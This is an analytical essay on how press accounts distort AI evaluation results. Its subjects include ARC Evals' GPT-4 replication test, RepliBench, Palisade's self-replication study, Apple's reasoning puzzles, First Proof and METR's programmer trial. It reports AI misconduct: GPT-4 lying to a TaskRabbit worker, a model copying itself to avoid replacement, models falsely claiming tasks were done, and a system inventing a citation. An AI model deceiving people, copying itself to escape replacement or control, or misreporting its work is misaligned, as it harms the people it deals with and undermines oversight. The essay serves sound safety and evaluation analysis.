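OpenAI mentioned the lack of fine-tuning as a reason to doubt GPT-4's failure at autonomous replication, because a model trained for the task might have done better. Futurism kept this qualifier but placed it next to GPT-4's lie, where it suggests that the model deceives people without special preparation.

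Mezha.Media included almost every qualifier, including that the final version of GPT-4 had not been tested and that a follow-up was planned, but its account of the finding was inconsistent. The article first reported, correctly, that GPT-4 was ineffective at "autonomous reproduction". Near the end, it misread "replication" as repeating the experiments and said that the AI had not itself tried to get a person to solve the CAPTCHA.

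Futurism made the same mistake as PCMag about the lie, reporting the model's reasoning as a prompt from the researchers. The mistake probably came from OpenAI's statement that the model reasoned this way "when prompted to reason out loud". The researchers had asked the model to show its reasoning, not to lie.

### What the researchers did to help

The team later published much of the record of the run. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the prompt told the model to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, so hiring someone was not the model's idea. The prompt also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a debit card and a false name, Mary Brown. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out the model's commands in a browser and described each page to it in text.

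The researcher also changed the course of the run once. After the worker had set up the account, another CAPTCHA blocked the model from logging in, and it proposed passing the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this reasoning with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle, asked whether the customer was a robot, and solved a second after hearing the model's excuse. The CAPTCHA had timed out by the time the model returned to submit the second answer, so the researcher ended the run, which is the best-known example of GPT-4 outwitting a person, with the task incomplete.

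The model came up with the lie itself, but the disclosure showed that people had chosen the website, the goal and one of the key steps. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that the model could plan and act independently.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes explained why the team had helped the model. The team expected others to build good browsing tools soon, so it let a person stand in for one. Researchers sometimes also picked the most promising of several outputs, or corrected mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove. They wanted to know whether a model would be dangerous if somebody fixed its smaller problems.

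If GPT-4 could not replicate even when people helped it past small obstacles, that is stronger evidence of inability than an unaided failure would be. The same help makes any success weaker evidence of ability. By not mentioning the help, OpenAI made the TaskRabbit episode look more impressive than it was and the negative result look less informative.

Later retellings often left out the disclosure. TIME's 2024 profile *Beth Barnes* described an experiment that "revealed that OpenAI's GPT-4 can purposely deceive people". That fall, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on American television as if the model had thought of TaskRabbit by itself.

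Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticized Harari's version as wildly misleading, but noted that it was nearly identical to OpenAI's own account. Four days after publication, the magazine corrected its description of the researchers' help. The corrected essay still attributes the test to OpenAI's researchers, and it says the model forgot what it was doing, when the model had proposed a different way past the puzzle. Like Harari, the essay discusses only the lie and doesn't mention that GPT-4 failed to replicate.

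### The fuller report of 2023

ARC Evals released a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, in August 2023, and published it as a paper that December. The team wrote 12 tasks, ranging from finding information in a file to fine-tuning an open model. It chose them so that an agent would probably be unable to replicate unless it could do almost all of them. It built four agents, each combining a scaffold with either GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. This time researchers did not help agents that got stuck, and changed an agent's behavior only to get past a refusal.

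The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones. In a phishing test with a volunteer as the target, for example, an agent based on GPT-4 researched a different person with the same name, designed an unconvincing login page and then got stuck clicking on the wrong part of a website.

ARC Evals concluded that casual users of these models, without access to fine-tuning, were very unlikely to come close to building an agent that could replicate. It did not think its agents showed the models' full abilities or gave a "robust upper-bound", because the quality of the scaffold and prompts made a large difference and both could be improved in many ways. It added that the tests could not rule out replication by near-future models.

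The study also showed that one of OpenAI's qualifiers mattered. The released GPT-4 completed three more of the tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had further trained it to be helpful and harmless, not to do anything resembling replication. Readers who applied the March result to the released model were relying on a test of a weaker one.

Even technical readers could mistake a report of the agents' failures for a claim about the model. One such reader, surprised that GPT-4 had failed to count the dogs in an image, tried the task with ChatGPT and got reasonable counts. A member of the team replied that nobody had claimed GPT-4 could not do it. The agents in the study had not completed the task when tested, but each had made only one attempt, and the team had seen some agents solve it or come close. The reader answered that the important question was whether any agent could ever do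 the task, given a reasonable number of tries and some assistance. Failures by four agents cannot answer that question, which is about the upper bound of what agents can do.

A later TIME feature about the same evaluators, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024), did put the limits of such tests in its headline, and warned in its summary that the tests were "far from ready".

### RepliBench

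In the June 2023 interview, Barnes also said that models "can in fact do a bunch of the basic components" of making money, acquiring resources and copying themselves to a server. OpenAI had reported three months earlier that GPT-4 was ineffective at replication. Both statements can be true, since a model that manages several of the parts may still be unable to put them together.

In April 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) released *RepliBench*, a benchmark that divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting copies to run on other computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to those computers while avoiding human control. These are divided into 20 families of tasks. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

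AISI tested seven models, giving them credit for a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of 20 counting only the hardest variants. Models did well at renting computing power and handling cryptocurrency. They struggled to set up lasting copies, get model weights past realistic defenses and pass banks' and payment companies' identity checks.

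Interpreting these results, AISI wrote that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate", but added that success on every task would not guarantee replication. A model that can complete each task separately may still fail when it has to combine them.

If a model succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all four 0.8^4, or about 41%, of the time. With ten steps, the figure is about 11%. A real agent might do better by retrying failed steps, or worse because a small early mistake ruined a later step.

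The inference from failure to inability can also be wrong, because it depends on AISI's breakdown of replication into components being right, as the institute acknowledged with the phrase "under the model we are considering". An AI model might find a way around a component. For example, AISI noted that failing identity checks would keep models out of the traditional financial system unless they had human helpers.

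To show that a model cannot replicate, a failure must also come from a lack of ability. Some models reported finishing a task when they had done nothing. Others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. AISI warned that such behavior could distort the results. It also expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially because better image generators had come out since the tests. Companies and regulators apply the inability argument to replication, but results like these support it only while models keep failing.

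In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that success on its replication tests rose from about 5% for models from 2023 to about 60% for models from 2025. The tests used simplified environments, and AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions. A 60% score on the components does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of replicating, or that it is 60% of the way to being able to.

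A score is easy to misread when it is reported alone. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks tests of dangerous abilities, has a *RepliBench* page that lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AISI reasons that a single component is enough to block replication if a model can neither do it nor get around it, so readers need to know which tasks the model failed. Two models could both score 68% if one failed every task about keeping access to computers and the other failed a few hard tasks of each kind, but only the first model's failures would give much reason to think it could not replicate. TakeOverBench does show that the figure has not been updated for 13 months, so readers can at least tell that it may be out of date.

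### The Palisade result

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that models had replicated themselves in a controlled setting. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time. Leaving out the conditions of a positive result like this makes models look more capable than the test showed.

A retelling such as "AI can now copy itself" leaves out several of those conditions. Palisade had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, so the 81% success rate is not a good guide to how often the attempts would succeed against well-secured computers.

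Claude copied an open model, whose weights anyone can download, rather than itself. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so Claude would have to steal them to replicate in the full sense. Getting weights past realistic defenses was one of the tasks models still struggled with in RepliBench.

Palisade measured whether models could replicate, so its results are not evidence that they would try to without instructions. People retelling an earlier case had already blurred this distinction. In a July 2025 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that its developers would replace it. He took this as a sign that the chatbot did not want to be shut down.

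Quanta Magazine compared the lecture with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. Apollo's researchers had told the model to achieve a goal at all costs and given it material that explained how it might copy itself. The comparison is not quite fair to Hinton, who named a different document, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, as the source. Hinton also argued, independently of the experiment, that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people do not behave this way, and that someone asked for a cup of coffee does not start gathering resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. Palisade's 81% measures ability, so it does not support either side.

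### Which qualifiers survived

Accounts of the 2023 result were most likely to keep the qualifiers about the model version and the lack of fine-tuning. Vice and Mezha.Media both reported them, though well below the headline. The first news stories could not mention the help from researchers, because OpenAI had left it out of the system card. Some people still left it out after ARC Evals disclosed it.

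The retellings of the GPT-4 test erred mostly towards alarm. They largely omitted the negative result and reported a partial success from the same set of tests, rather than overstating the failure as "AI cannot do this". Dropping the qualifiers on Palisade's result also errs towards alarm. These examples cannot show how common each error is, since most of the articles are about the TaskRabbit episode and people who found the failure reassuring had little reason to write about it.

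Some reports also erred towards reassurance. PCMag and Futurism made it sound as if GPT-4 had been told to lie. An essay in Quanta concluded from the researchers' heavy prompting that there is no reason to fear that AI will develop a will to live and then deceive or destroy people, unless people tell it to. The prompting does undermine Harari's and Hinton's stories, but staged tests of a few models cannot support such a broad conclusion about future ones.

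Forgetting the negative result also makes later findings harder to judge. A reader who remembers that GPT-4 tricked a worker in 2023, but not that it failed to replicate itself, has no baseline for judging the rise in AISI's scores or the replication that Palisade reported.

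## Tests said to show that models cannot reason

Most retellings of the GPT-4 replication test left out that the model had failed, whereas reports of reasoning tests have often made the failure the headline. The best-known example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. It tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer.

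### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen the questions during training. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 but models did worse, possibly because their training data included the 2024 questions. So the researchers chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

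In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

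The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and between DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it is based on. Some experiments also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

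On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On larger ones, both kinds scored zero or close to it, which Shojaee and colleagues called an "accuracy collapse". The number of moves a puzzle required did not reliably predict when models would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suspected that the web has fewer worked examples of River Crossing for models to learn from.

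"The Illusion of Thinking" also describes two other results as surprising. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to reason at less length, although it had plenty of tokens left. And when the prompt included pseudocode for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same size as without it.

In its limitations section, the paper describes the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" that may not represent problems that depend on knowledge of the world. The researchers could use most of the leading models only through the companies' interfaces, so they could not examine those models' internals. They also relied on puzzles in which a program can check every step, and cautioned that the analysis may not transfer to areas where such checking is impossible.

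### How people reported it

The title calls thinking an illusion and mentions none of those limits. The abstract says, more cautiously, that accuracy collapses "beyond certain complexities" and that the results raise questions about the models' reasoning.

The Guardian's headline was "Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems, study finds". This is close to the abstract's wording, but newspaper readers may not realize that one of the "complex problems" was a puzzle about getting three actors and three agents across a river. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of large language models (LLMs), titled an essay on the paper "A knockout blow for LLMs?" *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, reports that critics took the findings as conclusive evidence that the models lack real reasoning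 abilities. Defenders answered that the tests were flawed and the conclusions overstated.

The abstract refers to "frontier" reasoning models in general, but the experiments covered a handful of models from early 2025, none of which could run code. Even a headline that copied the abstract word for word would therefore have made a broad claim.

### The objection about length

The main objection is that a model that can solve the Tower of Hanoi may still run out of space to write the solution. Solving the puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, because the player has to move the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so a puzzle with 15 disks takes at least 32,767 moves.

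Lawsen (2025) estimated in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that each move takes about ten tokens, and the table uses that figure. The table's last column shows how often an answer would contain no mistakes if a model got each move right 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
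| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model has room to write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Apple's original experiments included puzzles with more than 12 disks, so some of the failures it reported were unavoidable.

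Lawsen also noticed a worse problem. Apple had counted the models' answers as failures on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which have no solution. Apple has since dropped these puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The revised paper understates the problem by describing the larger River Crossing puzzles as "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities".

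Lawsen asked several models for a short computer program that would print the moves for 15 disks, to test whether they knew the solution without making them write out every move. The models did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could not afford many trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about whether a model can work through the steps. They compared this to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand in an exam because software can do them. Both arguments are reasonable because the two tests measure different things. Someone who wants such problems solved can usually let the model write code, but the code doesn't show a researcher how well the model follows a long procedure.

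### The reply that Claude helped to write

Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to the contribution statement, Claude did enough to be first author, and Lawsen removed its name only because the preprint site does not allow AI authors. The acknowledgments are partly jokes, including one about Claude's trouble with quotation marks.

Lawsen later revised the reply and admitted two errors. The first version misstated the number of tokens per move. Its central calculation also assumed that models write out the list of moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, just before the size at which the models collapsed. Readers pointed out that models do not do this. Without the assumption, the limit is 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits". Lawsen noted that many readers had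 blamed the paper's mistakes on Claude, although a human reader of the draft had suggested this assumption.

Lawsen kept the conclusion but changed the reason, now arguing that models stop early because they expect the list of moves to be too long. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This probably explains some failures, but not the ones Apple describes in most detail. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. They were writing down moves that break the rules, not leaving moves out to shorten the answer.

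### Why supplying the algorithm did not help

The strongest evidence from Shojaee and colleagues at Apple is that models failed while still far below the token limit, even when given the algorithm. Following a method should be easier than finding one, so the researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as planning them.

The evidence is weaker for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode generates the correct moves in order, but the Checker Jumping pseudocode tries each possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

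The Tower of Hanoi result may have a simpler explanation than an inability to reason. As the last column of the table shows, a model that makes a mistake on one move in a hundred will solve most puzzles with five disks and almost none with nine or ten. Its accuracy seems to collapse, although its error rate per move stays the same. Giving such a model the algorithm would not help if it already knew the method.

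Apple's own figures fit this quite well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks. If its mistakes were independent, it got about 99.3% of its moves right. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of puzzles with nine disks, the size at which Apple says it collapsed.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea. The researchers gave models an explicit rule for each move and asked for only the first part of the ten-disk solution, varying its length. They also numbered the disks at random so that the models could not recite a memorized solution. Accuracy fell with length roughly as their model of accumulating errors predicted. They concluded that the failures came from many small random errors rather than a breakdown of reasoning.

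Shojaee and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. Models normally pick each word with some randomness, so the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 again without it. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. Random word choice is therefore not the main cause, but a model can make small mistakes at a steady rate for other reasons.

Accumulated slips explain the failures on River Crossing less well, because the models often broke a rule by the fourth of 11 moves. A model that breaks a rule so early in a short solution has probably misunderstood the rules or failed to check them. In one transcript, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a move might have broken a rule when it had not.

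### What happened when others ran the tests again

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that Apple had not tested. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position reached, so the model never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

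The result on River Crossing was very different when every puzzle had a solution. The model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It also had little trouble when the boat held two, including on the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of moves solve them. Apple had measured difficulty by the number of pairs, which turned out to be a poor measure.

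In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have even a 50% chance of doing this, a system must average fewer than one mistake in about 1.5 million moves. The researchers used MAKER, a system built around language models and designed to keep errors from accumulating. They agreed with Apple that a model working alone will almost surely fail a long enough task, and treated this as a reliability problem that engineers can solve.

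The re-tests support part of the Apple paper. Reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions, even when they had room to. The River Crossing result holds for the models Apple tested, but not for another model available that year. Neither result shows that the models' thinking was an illusion.

### Two headlines about the same mathematics test

In June 2026, journalists gave very different accounts of a test of research mathematics. Scientific American published Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). A week later, the Dubai newspaper Gulf News ran Husain's *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (2026). Both articles report the same results, which the mathematicians Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues published on June 10 in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026).

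The group had collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were scaffolds that university teams had built around public models. Thirty experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

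The best system, ProofCouncil, passed six of the ten problems. It gave no answer to a seventh because OpenAI's servers returned errors until time ran out. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem by itself, and ProofCouncil, which used the same model, did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. The organizers think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed the seventh. Six or seven out of ten earns about a C– or slightly less in an American school, so Howlett's headline matches the score. The comparison with school is misleading, though, because a C– student has failed to learn some of what the teacher taught, and nobody had taught these proofs to anyone.

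"Humans won" is harder to defend, because no human took the test. Each contributor brought a problem they had already solved, so people had a perfect score before the systems started. The people and the systems also had very different time limits. Problems that take mathematicians longer are evidently not always harder for models. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind their problem, and two of the AI systems produced essentially flawless proofs, one of them for $11. Larry Guth's problem took about two weeks at a third of working time, and all four systems failed it.

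The organizers had also chosen problems that were difficult for models. Before the test, the contributors tried them on several leading models with a limit of 30 minutes, and no model solved any of the ten final problems. This made the test more informative about the limits of AI, but a score on such problems is weak evidence of how models would do on a typical research problem.

Husain gives no scores and misstates why two strong systems, Google's Aletheia and the unreleased version of Claude Mythos, were absent. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), a Nature news story about the same test, explains that the rules allowed only models open to the public. Husain instead says that the organizers excluded the two systems because nobody could rule out human help. A reader who knows the actual rule can see that the test was not meant to show what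 the strongest AI systems could do. Harvard's own article about the test, Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, had the subheading "Humans still doing the heavy lifting".

The June score was surpassed four months later, in an October round with ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and that every problem was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. The only system built on an open model solved none, so the headline "AI fails every problem" would have been true of that system even though ProofCouncil solved nine in the same round.

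The two rounds are not directly comparable. Solutions to the new problems could be up to 12 pages long instead of eight, and wrong answers could now lose points, so a system had a reason to leave a problem blank. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, advises against pooling the results into one success rate. Some of its authors built one of the systems in the June test.

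*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz later passed on all ten June problems, one of them with a partial result. This is weaker evidence than a First Proof score, because AI models did the grading and the human solutions had been public since June 10.

### Failing tests that people find easy

Failures on simple tasks tend to impress readers more than failures on research mathematics. One such task is the Stroop test, a standard test of attention in psychology. People see the name of a color printed in a different color, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the color of the ink. This is difficult because people read the word automatically.

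*CogBattery* (2026) gave language models text versions of this and other psychological tests. The models were right 92.6% of the time when the word and the color matched and 55.5% of the time when they conflicted. People's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. In 37.6% of the conflicting cases, the models answered with the word itself.

Across all models, accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points more than it did in people. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the difference was about 9 points. It would be accurate to report that the models did far worse than people, but a story about "AI" based on the overall average would exaggerate the problem in the larger models. The text version also leaves out the time pressure of the original.

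The same study could have been reported as showing that models outperform people. On their first try at remembering a list of 16 words, the models recalled 13.5 on average and people 7.2. The higher score is not much of an achievement, since the list was still in the text the models were working from. Neither the Stroop test nor the memory test measures reasoning. The Stroop test measures how well someone resists a habitual response, while Apple's puzzles require a long chain of correct steps. Journalists who treat results from the Stroop test and Apple's puzzles as evidence that "AI can't think" are combining two unrelated weaknesses.

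### Two true headlines from one exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, was designed to measure failures on easy questions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts, in groups of four closely related ones, and the researchers ran it on 18 models.

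The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four prompts in a group right, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. An editor could therefore accurately write either "Top AI models get 97% of easy questions right" or "Top AI models stumble on one in seven sets of easy questions".

Most of the difference between the two scores is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all four right is 0.97^4, or about 89%. The same would be true of a person who was right 97% of the time. The stricter score is more useful to a business that wants to run a task many times without checking the results, because occasional errors will add up, while the 97% is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot one question.

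A third score counts a group as passed if it contains at least one success, and on this score the top five models got 100%. They evidently had the abilities that the questions test but did not use them every time. Kelly and colleagues make the same distinction. They present the exam as a test of reliability and do not conclude that the models cannot reason. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved seeing what was in a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

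The choice of questions also limits what the scores mean. The researchers started from errors that people had shared widely on social media, then wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure by a leading model should look absurd, a criterion they called "Shock Value". Bowman had warned about tests built from questions that models get wrong. These scores are less distorted than those in his examples, because one error by one model was enough for a question to qualify. But they don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because the researchers removed questions that all five models always got right. The models used for this selection were also older than some of the best available by November.

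### What AI has since done in mathematics

While these tests were in the news, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported results on long-standing problems in geometry, coding theory and other fields.

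In September, OpenAI proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. In November, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. That proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The steps of a proof depend on one another, like the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so models now take part in work that requires extremely long chains of correct reasoning. Unlike the models Apple tested, they have a program that catches their mistakes.

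Models still fail at most of the hard problems people give them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. That is a success rate of about 9%, counting partial results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems posed by Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. The headline "AI fails 97% of math test" would be accurate, but it would leave out that no human had solved any of the 68.

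### The dispute over the word "reason"

Few sceptics now base their argument on what models get wrong. The sceptics' stronger argument is that a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. Shojaee and colleagues refer to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese perfectly, without understanding any of them. Similarly, a model might produce correct proofs by recombining ones it has seen.

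First Proof offers some support for this. The organizers found that the systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Three of them solved a problem by Richard Schwartz about folded strips by adapting Schwartz's earlier proof, and two reused its labels. One system claimed to prove Guth's problem by inventing a theorem that restated the problem's result and attributing it to one of Guth's papers. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

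Other answers are hard to explain as recombination. ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes using a different approach from the human solution, and also proved a slightly stronger result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless, and the organizers called the approach novel.

Schwartz's problem is also a less clear case of copying than it seems. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a system would have to find its own proof or else recognize that the earlier paper was relevant, "understand its proofs", and translate them into a different setting. Three systems produced such a translation. Their failure to credit Schwartz would be plagiarism in a human author, but plagiarism is not evidence that someone cannot reason. A teacher would probably have taken the same translation by a graduate student as a sign of understanding. A sceptic who does not accept it as a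 sign of understanding in a model needs some reason other than the answer itself.

The sceptics' argument also applies to failures. If a correct proof does not show how a model reached it, an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi does not show why the model made it. The model might lack the method, or it might follow the method but lose track of a disk. Apple tried to get around this by studying the working that models write out. On easy puzzles, the models often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, they often stuck with an early mistake. This working is better evidence than a score alone, but other researchers have found that it does not always match the model's final answer, so it may not accurately record how the model reached that answer.

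Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "reasoning". Some people mean that a system can reach correct conclusions on new problems through many steps that depend on each other. Models' results in mathematics show that they can do this, though not every time. Others mean that a system that knows a procedure can carry it out at any length without error. The models Apple tested did not reason by that standard, but few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and Apple did not test people for comparison. Still others mean conscious understanding, and whether a model solves a puzzle does not settle whether it has that.

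The inference from "this model fails the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks" to "this model does not reason" depends on the premise that anything able to reason would have passed. That premise is doubtful for long puzzles, where a tiny error rate is enough to cause failure. It is more plausible for River Crossing with three pairs, which is short and has simple rules. Failure by every reasoning model, however prompted, would have been serious evidence of a missing ability, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle in the same year as Apple's study.

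## Trials in which AI gave people no measurable help

Apple and First Proof tested what models could do by themselves. The result of an uplift trial also depends on the people who take part. If AI makes no clear difference, the model may not have been able to help much, the participants may have used it badly, or there may have been too few of them to distinguish a real benefit from chance.

The measured effect of AI also depends on the choice of outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding. The firms' software output rose by less, and with agents this was because colleagues needed longer to review the code. Someone who measured only the firms' output would underestimate how much the tools helped with coding.

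### METR's trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They had contributed to large open-source projects, whose code is public, for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The same people worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between programmers are unlikely to explain the result.

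When they could use AI, the programmers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and ran Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in it. The researchers measured the change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

METR estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, based on 246 tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. It therefore found a slowdown rather than merely failing to find a benefit, though the data only just excluded no effect. The simple averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own predictions, and the 19% estimate corrects for that.

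Before the tasks, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI's suggestions were unreliable (the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of them), and the tools lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down. It was unclear whether poor elicitation contributed to the slowdown. Programmers with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, but the models generated few tokens, and untried methods might have made the AI more reliable.

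The researchers wrote that the slowdown does not imply that AI tools fail to help most programmers, and that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also thought that later models, or better use of the same ones, might speed up the programmers they studied. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on their own but typically left out tests or documentation.

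### Headlines about the slowdown

Reuters kept two qualifiers in its headline, *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds*, and its first sentence added that the programmers were working on code they knew. Ars Technica's headline, *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower* (2025), used the past tense, which makes clear that the slowdown happened to particular people. The Register used the present tense and referred to developers in general in *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*. In *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?*, ITPro told readers that the tools are "actually slowing developers down", but also mentioned that METR regarded the result as a single snapshot in a single setting.

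Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told LeadDev for *AI doesn't make devs as productive as they think, study finds* (2025) that METR would discourage anyone from reading the results as "AI slows down developers". Yet the paper's abstract includes the words "AI tooling slowed developers down", which are easily shortened to that reading. METR (2025) had expected people to overgeneralize the finding and chose the title of its main chart with that in mind. It considered the gap between programmers' beliefs about AI's effect and the actual effect to be the more robust result, and LeadDev's headline is about that gap.

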